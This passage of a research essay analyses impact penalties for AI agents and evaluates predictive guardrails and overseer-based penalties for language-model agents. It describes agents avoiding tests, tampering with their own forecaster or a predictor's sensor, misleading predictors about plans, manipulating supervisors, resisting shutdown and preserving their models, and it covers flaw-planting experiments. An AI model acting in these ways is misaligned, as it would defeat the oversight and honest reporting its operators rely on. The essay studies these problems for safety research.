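Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* removes this incentive by penalising each action separately. Each penalty is a sum of absolute changes, so it can't be negative, and a later action can't lower the total. If the oracle foresees the sneeze, answering adds 100 and destroying Florida adds another 120, for a total of 220, even though the second action makes the final world more like the baseline.

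Turner's baseline also changes as the agent learns, so the agent has no reason to make its old expectations come true. In one of his examples, an agent believes a human will probably leave it on, then sees the human preparing the off-switch. The agent now expects to be off if it does nothing, so resisting shutdown would be a large change from the new baseline.

However, separate penalties with a stepwise baseline also discourage useful repairs, as in the flooded house. Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019) includes Adam Gleave's example of an agent that has built most of a nuclear power plant and would be penalised for adding the safety features that prevent a release of radiation.

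Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a baseline that permits this kind of offsetting but not the kind that destroys Florida. They discuss a 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to allow all offsetting but reward the agent in every state where its task is complete. The reward would have to be large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work, but a reward that large might also outweigh side effects in those states. Some tasks are never complete. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task also has a reason to avoid shutdown.

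Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead, much as Taylor et al. did to exempt intended effects. The agent would not offset anything that follows from achieving its goal, but it could offset its other effects, for example by closing a door it opened on its way to the shops. This rule has the same weakness as Taylor et al.'s exemption. Radiation follows from running the power plant, so the agent would not offset it unless the designers had included safety in the goal.

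### Preparing for later tasks

An agent can also act in advance to reduce a penalty. Turner calls this *ex ante* offsetting and relies on intent verification to prevent it. His proof about later actions doesn't apply here, because an early action can reduce the penalties for the actions that follow.

Arbital describes an agent that has to paint cars pink. It uses paint containing tiny machines, which quietly build a system for controlling the weather. The system then cancels the disturbances from the agent's later tasks, so those tasks have less influence on the weather.

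Suppose the penalty is the predicted difference, as in the hurricane example, so that any disturbance of the air adds 0.99. Painting the cars adds 0.99 whether or not the paint builds a weather controller. If each of the next 100 tasks would also add 0.99, the controller can reduce later penalties by up to 99 points. The agent gains from this only if it cares about later penalties and each new task starts with a new baseline that includes the controller. If the penalty is a difference of predictions, the controller reduces later penalties by almost nothing, because unpredictable disturbances were never penalised. Building it would also change the weather forecast, which would add to the agent's penalty.

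It may be easier for an agent to change its next task than to control the weather. In another of Filan's cases, an agent predicts one evening that its supervisor will probably ask it the next day to cause an ice age. It can reduce its future impact by manipulating the supervisor into asking it to set the table instead. Filan thought every published method, in its default form, failed this test, though he later withdrew one argument that stepwise baselines fail it.

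The agent might also change what would happen if it did nothing. According to Arbital, Armstrong noticed that two agents can each appear to have no impact if either would do the whole job when the other failed. An agent could build a backup of itself during one task and then have almost no measured impact in the next. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each agent indifferent to the others' existence and outputs. If each agent calculates its penalty as though the other were off, the backup no longer hides the agent's impact.

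But the same assumption can hide an effect that needs both agents. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in a scheme for deflecting an asteroid with a laser. One agent supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each assumes that the other is off. One coordinate isn't enough to aim the laser at the asteroid, so each agent counts its own impact as low, even though together they deflect it.

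Under AUP, the agent can also gain by restricting its own later choices, because the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve. Suppose the factory agent has to bring in ten loads of fuel, and each load adds 1 to the penalty because the agent could use it to stack more pallets. If the agent first locks its forklift for the rest of the job, for a one-time penalty of 3, the fuel no longer helps it stack pallets. The total penalty falls from 10 to 3, although the same fuel arrives. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces this kind of incentive to the penalty's use of the best policies available to the agent. Resetting the baseline at every step isn't the cause.

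### A reason to avoid a test

An agent can sometimes lower its penalty by choosing not to learn something, without changing the outside world. The following derivation does not come from the literature on impact penalties.

Suppose the level of algae in a lake will be high or low this summer, with equal probability. The factory agent can release a compound that turns a high level low and a low level high. Releasing it saves the factory money, worth 0.3 points. The penalty is the total variation distance between the forecasts with and without the release, and μ is 1.

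Without a test, the agent forecasts a 50% chance of a high level whether or not it releases the compound. The penalty is 0, so the agent releases the compound and scores 0.3. If a free test first shows that the level will be high without the release, the agent forecasts a low level with it. The penalty for releasing the compound is then 1, and the score would be −0.7. The penalty and score are the same if the test shows that the level will be low without the release.

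An imperfect test has a smaller effect:

| Accuracy of the test | Penalty for releasing | Score for releasing | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0.3 | Release |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Release |
| 75% | 0.5 | −0.2 | Leave the lake alone |
| 100% | 1 | −0.7 | Leave the lake alone |

The agent does best with no information, so it will refuse every informative test. It would refuse even the perfect test if that test also showed it how to save more money. If the savings raised the value of the release to 0.5, the agent would still leave the lake alone after testing and score 0. The penalty applies only to a tested release, although an untested one disturbs the lake just as much.

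### Why learning can raise the penalty

The same thing can happen whenever the agent doesn't know which way its action will push an outcome. Let b_i be the probability that the agent gives to hidden state i, such as a high level of algae. If state i is the true one, outcome v has probability p_i(v) with the action and q_i(v) without it. The penalty is then

R(b) = ½ × sum over v of | sum over i of b_i × (p_i(v) − q_i(v)) |

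While the agent is unsure, positive and negative terms inside the bars can cancel. For the outcome "high", the release contributes −1 if the level would have been high and +1 if it would have been low. With a weight of one half each, these terms sum to zero. A test removes one of them, so the other is no longer cancelled.

The agent's possible beliefs after a test, weighted by how likely each result is, average out to its belief before the test. R is a *convex* function of belief, meaning that its value at an average of beliefs is never greater than the average of its values at those beliefs. Learning can therefore raise the expected penalty for a given action but can't lower it. The same is true for the earth mover's distance, the maximum over cells, and the change in the expected value of a fixed utility function.

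Learning more may not raise the agent's average penalty if every possible test result would show that its action changes the outcome in the same direction. Suppose a chemical will cause either one death or three, with equal probability, and the penalty is the size of the change in the expected number of deaths. The penalty is 2 before a test and either 1 or 3 afterwards, which again averages 2. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest when the agent's action could either cause a harm or prevent it.

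Ordinary decision theory gives no such reason to avoid free information. In *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer and colleagues contrast deliberate ignorance with the standard economic model, where free information can't have a negative expected value because the decision-maker can ignore it. An agent with an impact penalty can't ignore the test, because the result changes the forecasts used to calculate its score. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review a similar idea about people, who may have a reason to avoid free and useful information if it affects their utility directly.

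AUP works differently because better information also changes what the agent could achieve. Suppose one auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the algae level ends up high. The agent can achieve only 0.5 without the test, whether or not it plans to release the compound, but it can achieve 1 with the test. If the test is available only today, taking it adds 0.5 to the penalty for this goal. AUP can therefore discourage the test itself, because it counts knowledge as a gain in power.

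### Fixing the forecast before the test

The algae agent avoids the test because its penalty for the release depends on what it believes afterwards. Its designers could instead calculate the penalty for its whole plan at one earlier time, using only what it believes then, as in Armstrong's design with a master AI and a disciple. Applied to the lake, this gives:

| Plan, judged before the test | Chance of a high level without the agent | Chance with the agent | Penalty |
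|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Test, then release whatever the result | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Test, then release only if the level would be high | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

Taking the test now carries no penalty in itself, because the agent can take it and then act as it would have anyway. The agent is penalised for using the result to make a low level more likely. If the agent can commit to its plan, a harmless test can't reduce the best score it can get.

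This approach can also handle risks that the agent has already considered. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the chemical in its tanks would kill one person, and a test would show whether it is harmless. Draining the tanks is worth 0.05 points, and the penalty is 1 point per expected death. A plan to drain them whatever the result scores 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. A plan to drain them only if the chemical is harmless scores 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, so the agent chooses the second plan. But if the agent has never considered that a town might drink from the river, finding the town later doesn't change its penalty.

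The fixed forecast also exempts some deliberate interference. In the second row of the table, the agent knows exactly how the release will affect the lake but still receives no penalty. Similarly, suppose the factory's owner is equally likely to ask later for a high or a low level. A plan to produce whichever level the owner requests leaves the early forecast at 50%, even though the agent will completely control the lake. An assistant whose instructions vary widely could avoid much of its penalty this way.

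Designers could make a new forecast at the start of each task, after the instructions arrive. An agent that cares about later penalties would then have a reason to stay ignorant between tasks.

Both forecasts also have to stay fixed. Suppose an agent thinks on Monday that it has a 10% chance of being shut down on Wednesday, then learns on Tuesday that the chance is 99%. If it compares its new forecast with Monday's baseline, the difference is 89 percentage points, which it could reduce by resisting shutdown. Turner's moving baseline avoids this problem, but a penalty that updates with the agent's beliefs can bring back the incentive to avoid evidence.

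Another remedy is to calculate the penalty separately for each possible test result and take the average, whether or not the agent takes the test. The release then has a penalty of 1 in every case, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. But if the designers average over every possible arrangement of air molecules, the penalty for opening a window returns to 0.99. They would have to choose which unknown facts to treat as known to the agent, and it would be sensible to include the level of algae but not the position of every air molecule.

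### Tampering with the agent's forecaster

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an agent might change its own probability estimator, P'. The agent uses P' to calculate the penalty, R, so changing P' could alter the penalty without making the agent's actions any less harmful.

Suppose draining the tanks is worth 5 points and has a penalty of 10. The agent could first modify P' to give the same forecast whatever the agent does, then drain the tanks with a calculated penalty of 0. If the agent judges this plan with its current P', it still expects the damage, and the plan scores −5. If it instead uses the penalty that the modified P' will produce, the plan scores 5.

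Armstrong and Levinstein's partial answer relies on the first kind of agent. An agent committed to low impact should make sure that its future versions have at least as low an impact. They write that this argument "does not feel fully reassuring", because a programming mistake could defeat it. They recommend defining P' abstractly rather than as the output of a particular box, which an agent could physically alter. Even an abstract definition might omit predictions that the agent makes elsewhere, such as when processing camera images. They also raise the more general concern that an agent will try to change any goal that is not a utility function.

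*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar problem for rewards. In one of its grid worlds, an agent earns reward for each diamond that its camera shows in a goal area. The agent can raise its reward by adding fake diamonds to the camera's image. One solution, which the paper credits to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. The agent knows that it added the fake diamonds, so they don't make it believe that it has collected more.

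An impact penalty based on the agent's beliefs would have the same advantage. Even if the agent covers a river sensor before draining its tanks, it still expects the chemical to enter the river. But the penalty depends on how the agent represents its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model stores 90% confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If one model replaced the other, a reward function that uses the first number would favour the opposite behaviour.

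An agent that anticipates such a change may therefore try to preserve its current model, even if engineers want to improve it. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan as though their current model will continue to choose their actions. This removes the reason to protect the model from changes, but the engineers would still have to make sure the penalty was calculated correctly from the new model.

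### Tampering with a separate predictor

A separate predictor solves part of the problem. If it receives the algae test results regardless of what the agent chooses to learn, the agent can't lower its penalty by avoiding the test. The agent also can't change the predictor by rewriting its own code.

But a separate predictor needs information from the world, and the agent may be able to corrupt that information. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason not to tamper with observations it needs for its own decisions. If the reward function uses different observations from the agent, this reason disappears and the incentive to tamper grows. For example, the factory agent could put the predictor's river sensor in a bucket of clean water while still using its own sensor. It could also mislead the predictor about its plan by saying it will rinse the tanks when it intends to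 drain them.

Basing the penalty on whichever forecast shows the larger change would often help. If the agent moves the predictor's sensor, the agent's own forecast still includes the chemical. If the agent refuses a test, the predictor's forecast still includes the algae. The rule fails if the agent avoids learning about an effect and also keeps the predictor from learning about it, for instance by destroying the only test kit.

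Whether the agent can gain this way also depends on when the predictor calculates the penalty. If it evaluates the whole plan before the agent starts, it can count the damage that would follow once the agent moves the sensor. If it calculates a new penalty before every action, the agent may receive a small penalty for moving the sensor and then none for draining the tanks. Evaluating the whole plan first prevents this as long as the predictor receives an accurate plan, but it leaves out anything the agent or the predictor discovers later.

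Everitt and colleagues analyse another approach for reward functions that people update. The agent follows the reward function that would have existed if it had acted according to a fixed, safe policy, so it gains nothing by corrupting the actual one. Designers could similarly use the forecasts that the predictor would have made if the agent had never touched its sensors or software. Working out what those forecasts would have been is itself a difficult prediction. The penalty might also ignore a genuine correction that engineers made to the predictor only because the agent's behaviour had revealed a fault.

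## How well do predicted consequences work as a safeguard in language-model agents?

An agent that operates a computer can delete files, send emails and change settings, and any harm may appear long after the agent has finished. Some recent safeguards, which researchers call *predictive guardrails*, use a language model to predict the consequences of a proposed action. Based on that prediction, they allow the action, request a different one or block it.

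The predictor is a kind of world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a *language world model* as a text generator that predicts what the agent will observe next, given the interaction history and the agent's current action. If the agent runs a script that needs more memory than the machine has, the model should produce the resulting error message.

### A written policy in place of a baseline

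Suppose an agent needs to free up disk space and proposes deleting old log files. An impact penalty would forecast the world with and without the deletion and turn the difference into a number. A predictive guardrail usually makes one forecast, for instance that auditors will no longer be able to trace who changed the accounts. It then checks the forecast against a written safety policy, which might forbid destroying audit records.

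The policy has one clear advantage over an impact penalty, which counts the freed disk space as a change unless the designers exempt it. No sensible policy forbids the result the user asked for. But the policy brings back the problem of the endless list of prohibitions, because the guardrail may not act on a foreseen consequence that no rule covers.

Without a baseline, the guardrail can also attribute harm to the agent that would happen anyway. Suppose the computer will delete the logs tonight whatever the agent does. In an impact penalty, that loss appears in both forecasts, so it cancels out. A guardrail with a single forecast might block a harmless action because the forecast includes the loss of the logs.

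### Short-term and long-term predictions in SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a Python project. It upgrades the computer's main copy of Python, which solves the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version. A *reactive* guardrail, which judges only the current state and action, would probably allow the upgrade.

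For each proposed action, SafePred's world model receives a text description of the screen, the task, the safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It then works through three stages in a single response:

1. It predicts what will change on the screen, such as a dialog opening. It also predicts the longer-term effect on the task, including obstacles and changes that the agent can't undo.
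2. It lists any policies that the action would violate and explains why. A rule converts the violations into a risk score.
3. If the score is too high, it suggests a safer action.

The threshold in the published examples is 0.7. Above it, the agent has to revise both its action and its plan. The long-term prediction is a summary, with no fixed penalty horizon and no simulation of the steps in between. Chen and colleagues chose a summary because they consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when the screen can change unexpectedly.

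One policy forbids any action that is irrelevant to the task or hinders it, so the risk score covers failure as well as harm. In one published case, the agent proposes emailing material to a stranger, following an instruction in a document. In another, it keeps opening the same bookmark dialog without making progress. Both actions receive a risk score of 0.8. An impact penalty should score these cases differently, since opening a dialog again changes almost nothing.

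### What prediction added

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two collections of computer tasks. They used 100 tasks from OS-Harm, set in ordinary desktop programs, where the agent might misbehave on its own or follow malicious instructions planted in its surroundings (*prompt injection*). WASP tests prompt injection on websites. GPT-4o operated the computer in every condition, and Qwen3-Max supplied SafePred's predictions.

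| Safeguard | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure. SafePred and HarmonyGuard both used Qwen3-Max, so a stronger supervising model doesn't explain the difference between them. But SafePred also rewrites the agent's plan, and these totals don't separate the benefit of prediction from the benefit of better planning. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the policy.

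All the WASP attacks count as short-term risks, so the evidence about delayed consequences comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks. Chen and colleagues selected these for risks such as hidden security flaws or changes that make later auditing harder. The next table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks. The paper lists SafePred as completing 35% of the 44 tasks, the same figure it gives for all 100 tasks, but its other results imply 11 of 44, or 25%.

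| Safeguard | Followed policy (of 44) | Completed task (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| SafePred without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |

General safety instructions also achieved perfect compliance without predicting consequences, but the agent completed only one task. Compliance alone therefore can't show that a safeguard works by predicting consequences. SafePred offers better evidence because it achieved the same compliance while the agent completed 11 tasks, and removing its long-term prediction returned both figures to their levels without a safeguard.

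However, the effect is small, with only three tasks changing from violation to compliance. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still have favoured SafePred one time in eight. The agent followed the policy on 41 of the 44 tasks even without a safeguard, so the test had little room to show an improvement. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations and represent delayed harm poorly.

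### Smaller predictors and bad warnings

The choice of predictor affected task completion more than compliance. Across the six models tested as predictors, compliance on OS-Harm ranged from 92% to 99%, compared with 87% without a safeguard. Task completion ranged from 19% to 38%, and only two predictors raised it more than two percentage points above the original 22%. Chen and colleagues found that smaller models without special training often misclassified reasonable exploration as high-risk.

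They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 1,400 predictions by larger models. It reached 94% compliance and 23% completion, compared with 99% and 35% for Qwen3-Max. Its training examples came from OS-Harm, the same benchmark they tested it on, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

One of SafePred's main failures was that it sometimes couldn't tell signs of an attack on the screen from harmless content, which made its risk assessments inaccurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to vague policies. Even a correct prediction of the next screen doesn't help if the policy doesn't make clear which outcomes are harmful.

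### Giving an agent access to predictions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ask separately whether giving predictions more influence over an agent makes it safer, whether the predictions are reliable, and whether the agent uses what they contain.

For the first question, they compared agents with no external predictor, agents that could consult one, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based gate. They tested the agents on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. In the main comparison, the same model chose the actions and predicted their results.

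Predictions helped little when agents could choose whether to use them. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of office runs and in at most 16% of household runs. The office safety score rose for two of the four agents and fell for the other two. A compulsory gate had a larger effect. Each cell below gives the result without prediction, then with the gate.

| Agent | Office safety score | Office completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
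|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate raised every agent's office safety score, but only Gemini clearly completed more household tasks safely. It also used about six times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks.

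### Predicting several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions themselves on recordings of earlier runs. They gave a predictor the run up to a certain action, and it had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The later action was at most six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

Overall accuracy was often high because most actions were safe. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a predictor flags 3 of those and 1 safe action. It is right about 92 of the 100, but its *recall*, the share of risky actions it finds, is only 30%. Recall fell sharply for several models beyond the first action, even where accuracy stayed fairly steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall was comparatively stable when it judged the later action directly, and some other models' recall recovered at later steps.

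Simulating the intermediate steps didn't reliably help either. With the full policy, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate six actions ahead when it predicted each step in turn than when it judged the sixth action directly, but it found fewer of the risky actions.

This test differs from predicting an action's impact in two ways. First, the predictor has to forecast what the agent will do next as well as how the computer will respond. Second, a later action may be risky even if the current one didn't cause the risk. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent reads a report, drafts a summary and then publishes private details. A predictor can correctly forecast the publication after the agent opens the report, but opening the report might not affect whether the agent publishes the details. An impact penalty would need a second forecast of what would happen if the agent left the report closed.

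Other tests have found that models do worse over several steps than over one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes tests in which models were fairly good at identifying a computer's next state but much worse at planning a whole procedure. In ENACT, a benchmark set in physical environments, leading models performed near chance when reasoning several steps forward, while humans remained highly accurate.

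Better prediction doesn't guarantee better action. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared models trained to predict the true next observation with models trained on mismatched observations. In a text-based household simulation, training on mismatched observations reduced prediction accuracy by 29.8%, but success on the first attempt differed by only 2.75 percentage points. Across three settings, accuracy fell by 15.3% to 61.6%, and the difference in success never exceeded 2.75 points. These tests measured task success rather than safety, but they show that an agent can benefit from prediction training without learning to predict correctly.

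### Replacing the predictions with nonsense

For their third question, Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions that the gate and the agent received:

- *Empty* removed the explanation.
- *Irrelevant* replaced it with unrelated text.
- *Corrupt* damaged its key words.
- *Filler* replaced it with uninformative text of about the same length.
- *Full Inversion* reversed the prediction, so that risky actions appeared safe and safe actions appeared risky.

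They also tried replacing the prediction with a trial run. The system carried out the proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and reported what happened.

Qwen3.5-27B's office safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 with irrelevant explanations, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also scored higher on safety and lower on completion when its explanations were empty, irrelevant or corrupted. Gemini scored lower on both measures.

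The predictions may still have made a difference, because the first four changes kept the original judgement about whether the action was risky. The gate could still stop the right actions for the right reasons, even though the agent received a useless explanation. An agent that doesn't know why an action failed may abandon that part of the task, which would improve safety but reduce completion. Similarly, when SafePred's agent wasn't given the explanation of the risk, it still followed the policy on all 44 long-term tasks but completed only 7.

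Full Inversion tests the judgement itself. The table gives the office safety score, then the completion score.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

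Reversed predictions gave every agent its highest safety score in the table. Most actions are safe, so a gate that uses reversed predictions blocks most of them, and the agent breaks few rules because it does almost nothing. An impact penalty with a very large weight has the same effect. A higher safety score can therefore come from caution alone, even if the forecasts are wrong.

Reversing the judgements ruined the agents' completion scores, so the judgements did contain useful information. Researchers could measure how much of the safety gain came from that information by comparing the gate with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are risky, and the normal gate blocks 20, including 8 of the risky ones. A random gate that blocked 20 would stop about 2 risky actions, so the information in the judgements would account for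 the other 6. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report this comparison.

Replacing normal predictions with an action's actual effects in the sandbox raised Gemini's safety score by 10 points and slightly improved completion, but made little difference to the safety of the other two agents. Inaccurate prediction therefore seems to have been part of the problem, at least for Gemini. The sandbox checks only one action at a time, so it can't reveal harm that depends on later actions.

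Recorded cases show how agents can misuse a forecast. In one, an agent filed a compliance report after receiving a prediction of zero risk, and the evaluator then found that the agent had broken a rule about access to information. In another, a gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off, which the simulation didn't allow. The agent proposed pouring again while the strip was still on, and the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold. The gate allowed the action, which failed the safety check.

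### Adjusting the penalty weight from experience

Overman and Bayati keep the form of AUP's penalty but don't require any prediction. They replace AUP's Q-values with scores from *overseers*, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that can score an action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is.

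An overseer could base its score on a forecast, or just as well on the action's coding style. The penalty measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the baseline, so it also grows if they rate the action as safer than the baseline.

Instead of choosing the weight λ beforehand, the designers choose an acceptable rate of violations, α. After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the coding experiment, and updates the weight:

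new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The step size η controls how quickly the weight λ changes. Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and α is 0.1. If the agent commits a violation, the weight rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.47. One violation raises the weight as much as nine safe actions lower it.

Now let the agent choose between three pieces of code with the following invented scores.

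| Code | Usefulness U | Penalty Δ | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Minimal (baseline) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent first chooses the thorough code. If that code contains a violation, the higher weight λ makes the agent prefer the moderate code next time. After eight safe choices, λ has fallen to 0.53 and the thorough code ranks first again. This addresses the difficulty Armstrong and Levinstein saw in choosing μ, but the system finds the right weight by allowing and observing some violations.

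### What the guarantee covers

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

Here λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0, and η and α are still 0.3 and 0.1, the limit is 65% after 20 actions and 13.7% after 300, and it approaches 10% as n grows.

The proof holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. It assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other action receives some penalty, and that the numbers of states and actions are finite. The system must also learn the true loss after each action. If a loss may take up to D further actions to be discovered, the limit rises by D/n. For a security flaw discovered 1,000 actions later, the limit stays above 100% for roughly the first 1,100 actions,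 so it guarantees nothing during that time.

A limit on the average rate also permits a rare catastrophe. Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the overseers' judgement is either. If they gave random scores that always differed from the baseline's, λ would rise after violations until the agent chose the baseline often enough. Better overseers allow a lower λ and should let the agent do more useful work.

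### Comparing the overseers with a coin

The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a moderate and a minimal solution. About half of the thorough solutions were written under secret instructions to plant a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it with four randomly chosen project files. The minimal solution served as the baseline and never contained a planted flaw.

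Always choosing the minimal solution solved 12% of the problems. Always choosing the thorough one solved 29%, but 55% of the choices contained a planted flaw. Tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two policies could produce any flaw rate between theirs without examining the code. The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows how many problems this random choice would solve on average at the same flaw rate.

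| Target α | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved with overseers | Problems solved with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The flaw rate followed the target closely, as Overman and Bayati intended. But the overseers solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than the coin would have. Almost all the safety in this experiment came from choosing the minimal solution more often rather than from recognising which solutions contained flaws.

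The overseers seem to have helped more in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with ethical choices. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations on 21.5% of steps and earned 54 points. An agent with a 15% target committed them on 12.7% of steps and earned 55.5 points. Choosing at random before each game between the unconstrained agent and the safest available actions would earn about 46 points at the same 12.7% violation rate. The constrained agent outperformed this random choice in five of the six combinations of game and target, though rewards varied widely between runs.

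An appendix compares the method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a grid world where wildlife is common in summer and scarce in winter. Here the overseers' scores were true Q-values, so they accounted for future effects. The adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the fixed weight 62, at almost equal violation rates (22.9% and 22.5%). Both methods used the same Q-values, so the improvement came from adjusting the weight rather than from better forecasts.

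### Safer behaviour or correct foresight?

All three studies report some safer behaviour, but only Zhao and colleagues checked predictions of risk several actions ahead against what later happened. They found the predictions unreliable. Overman and Bayati measured violations and useful work, which was enough for their purpose because their guarantee does not cover foresight.

Chen and colleagues come closest to linking long-term prediction to safer results, because the outcomes of three OS-Harm tasks changed when they removed it. They didn't score the predicted consequences. In a separate test on recorded WASP runs, SafePred correctly labelled 90.6% of steps as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard. These labels concern immediate risks, and a guardrail can detect a dangerous email without predicting what its recipient will do.

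Researchers could test foresight directly by comparing each predicted consequence with the actual difference between taking the action and doing nothing. This is easier on a computer than in a house, because they can copy the whole system before the agent acts. They could carry out the action in one copy and the null action in the other, let both run for a day, and compare the files, settings and scheduled jobs. Zhao and colleagues' sandbox already provides the first copy for a single action. Adding the second would let researchers observe the inaction baseline, at least for effects that stay inside the machine. The comparison would not show how a person responds to an email the agent sends.
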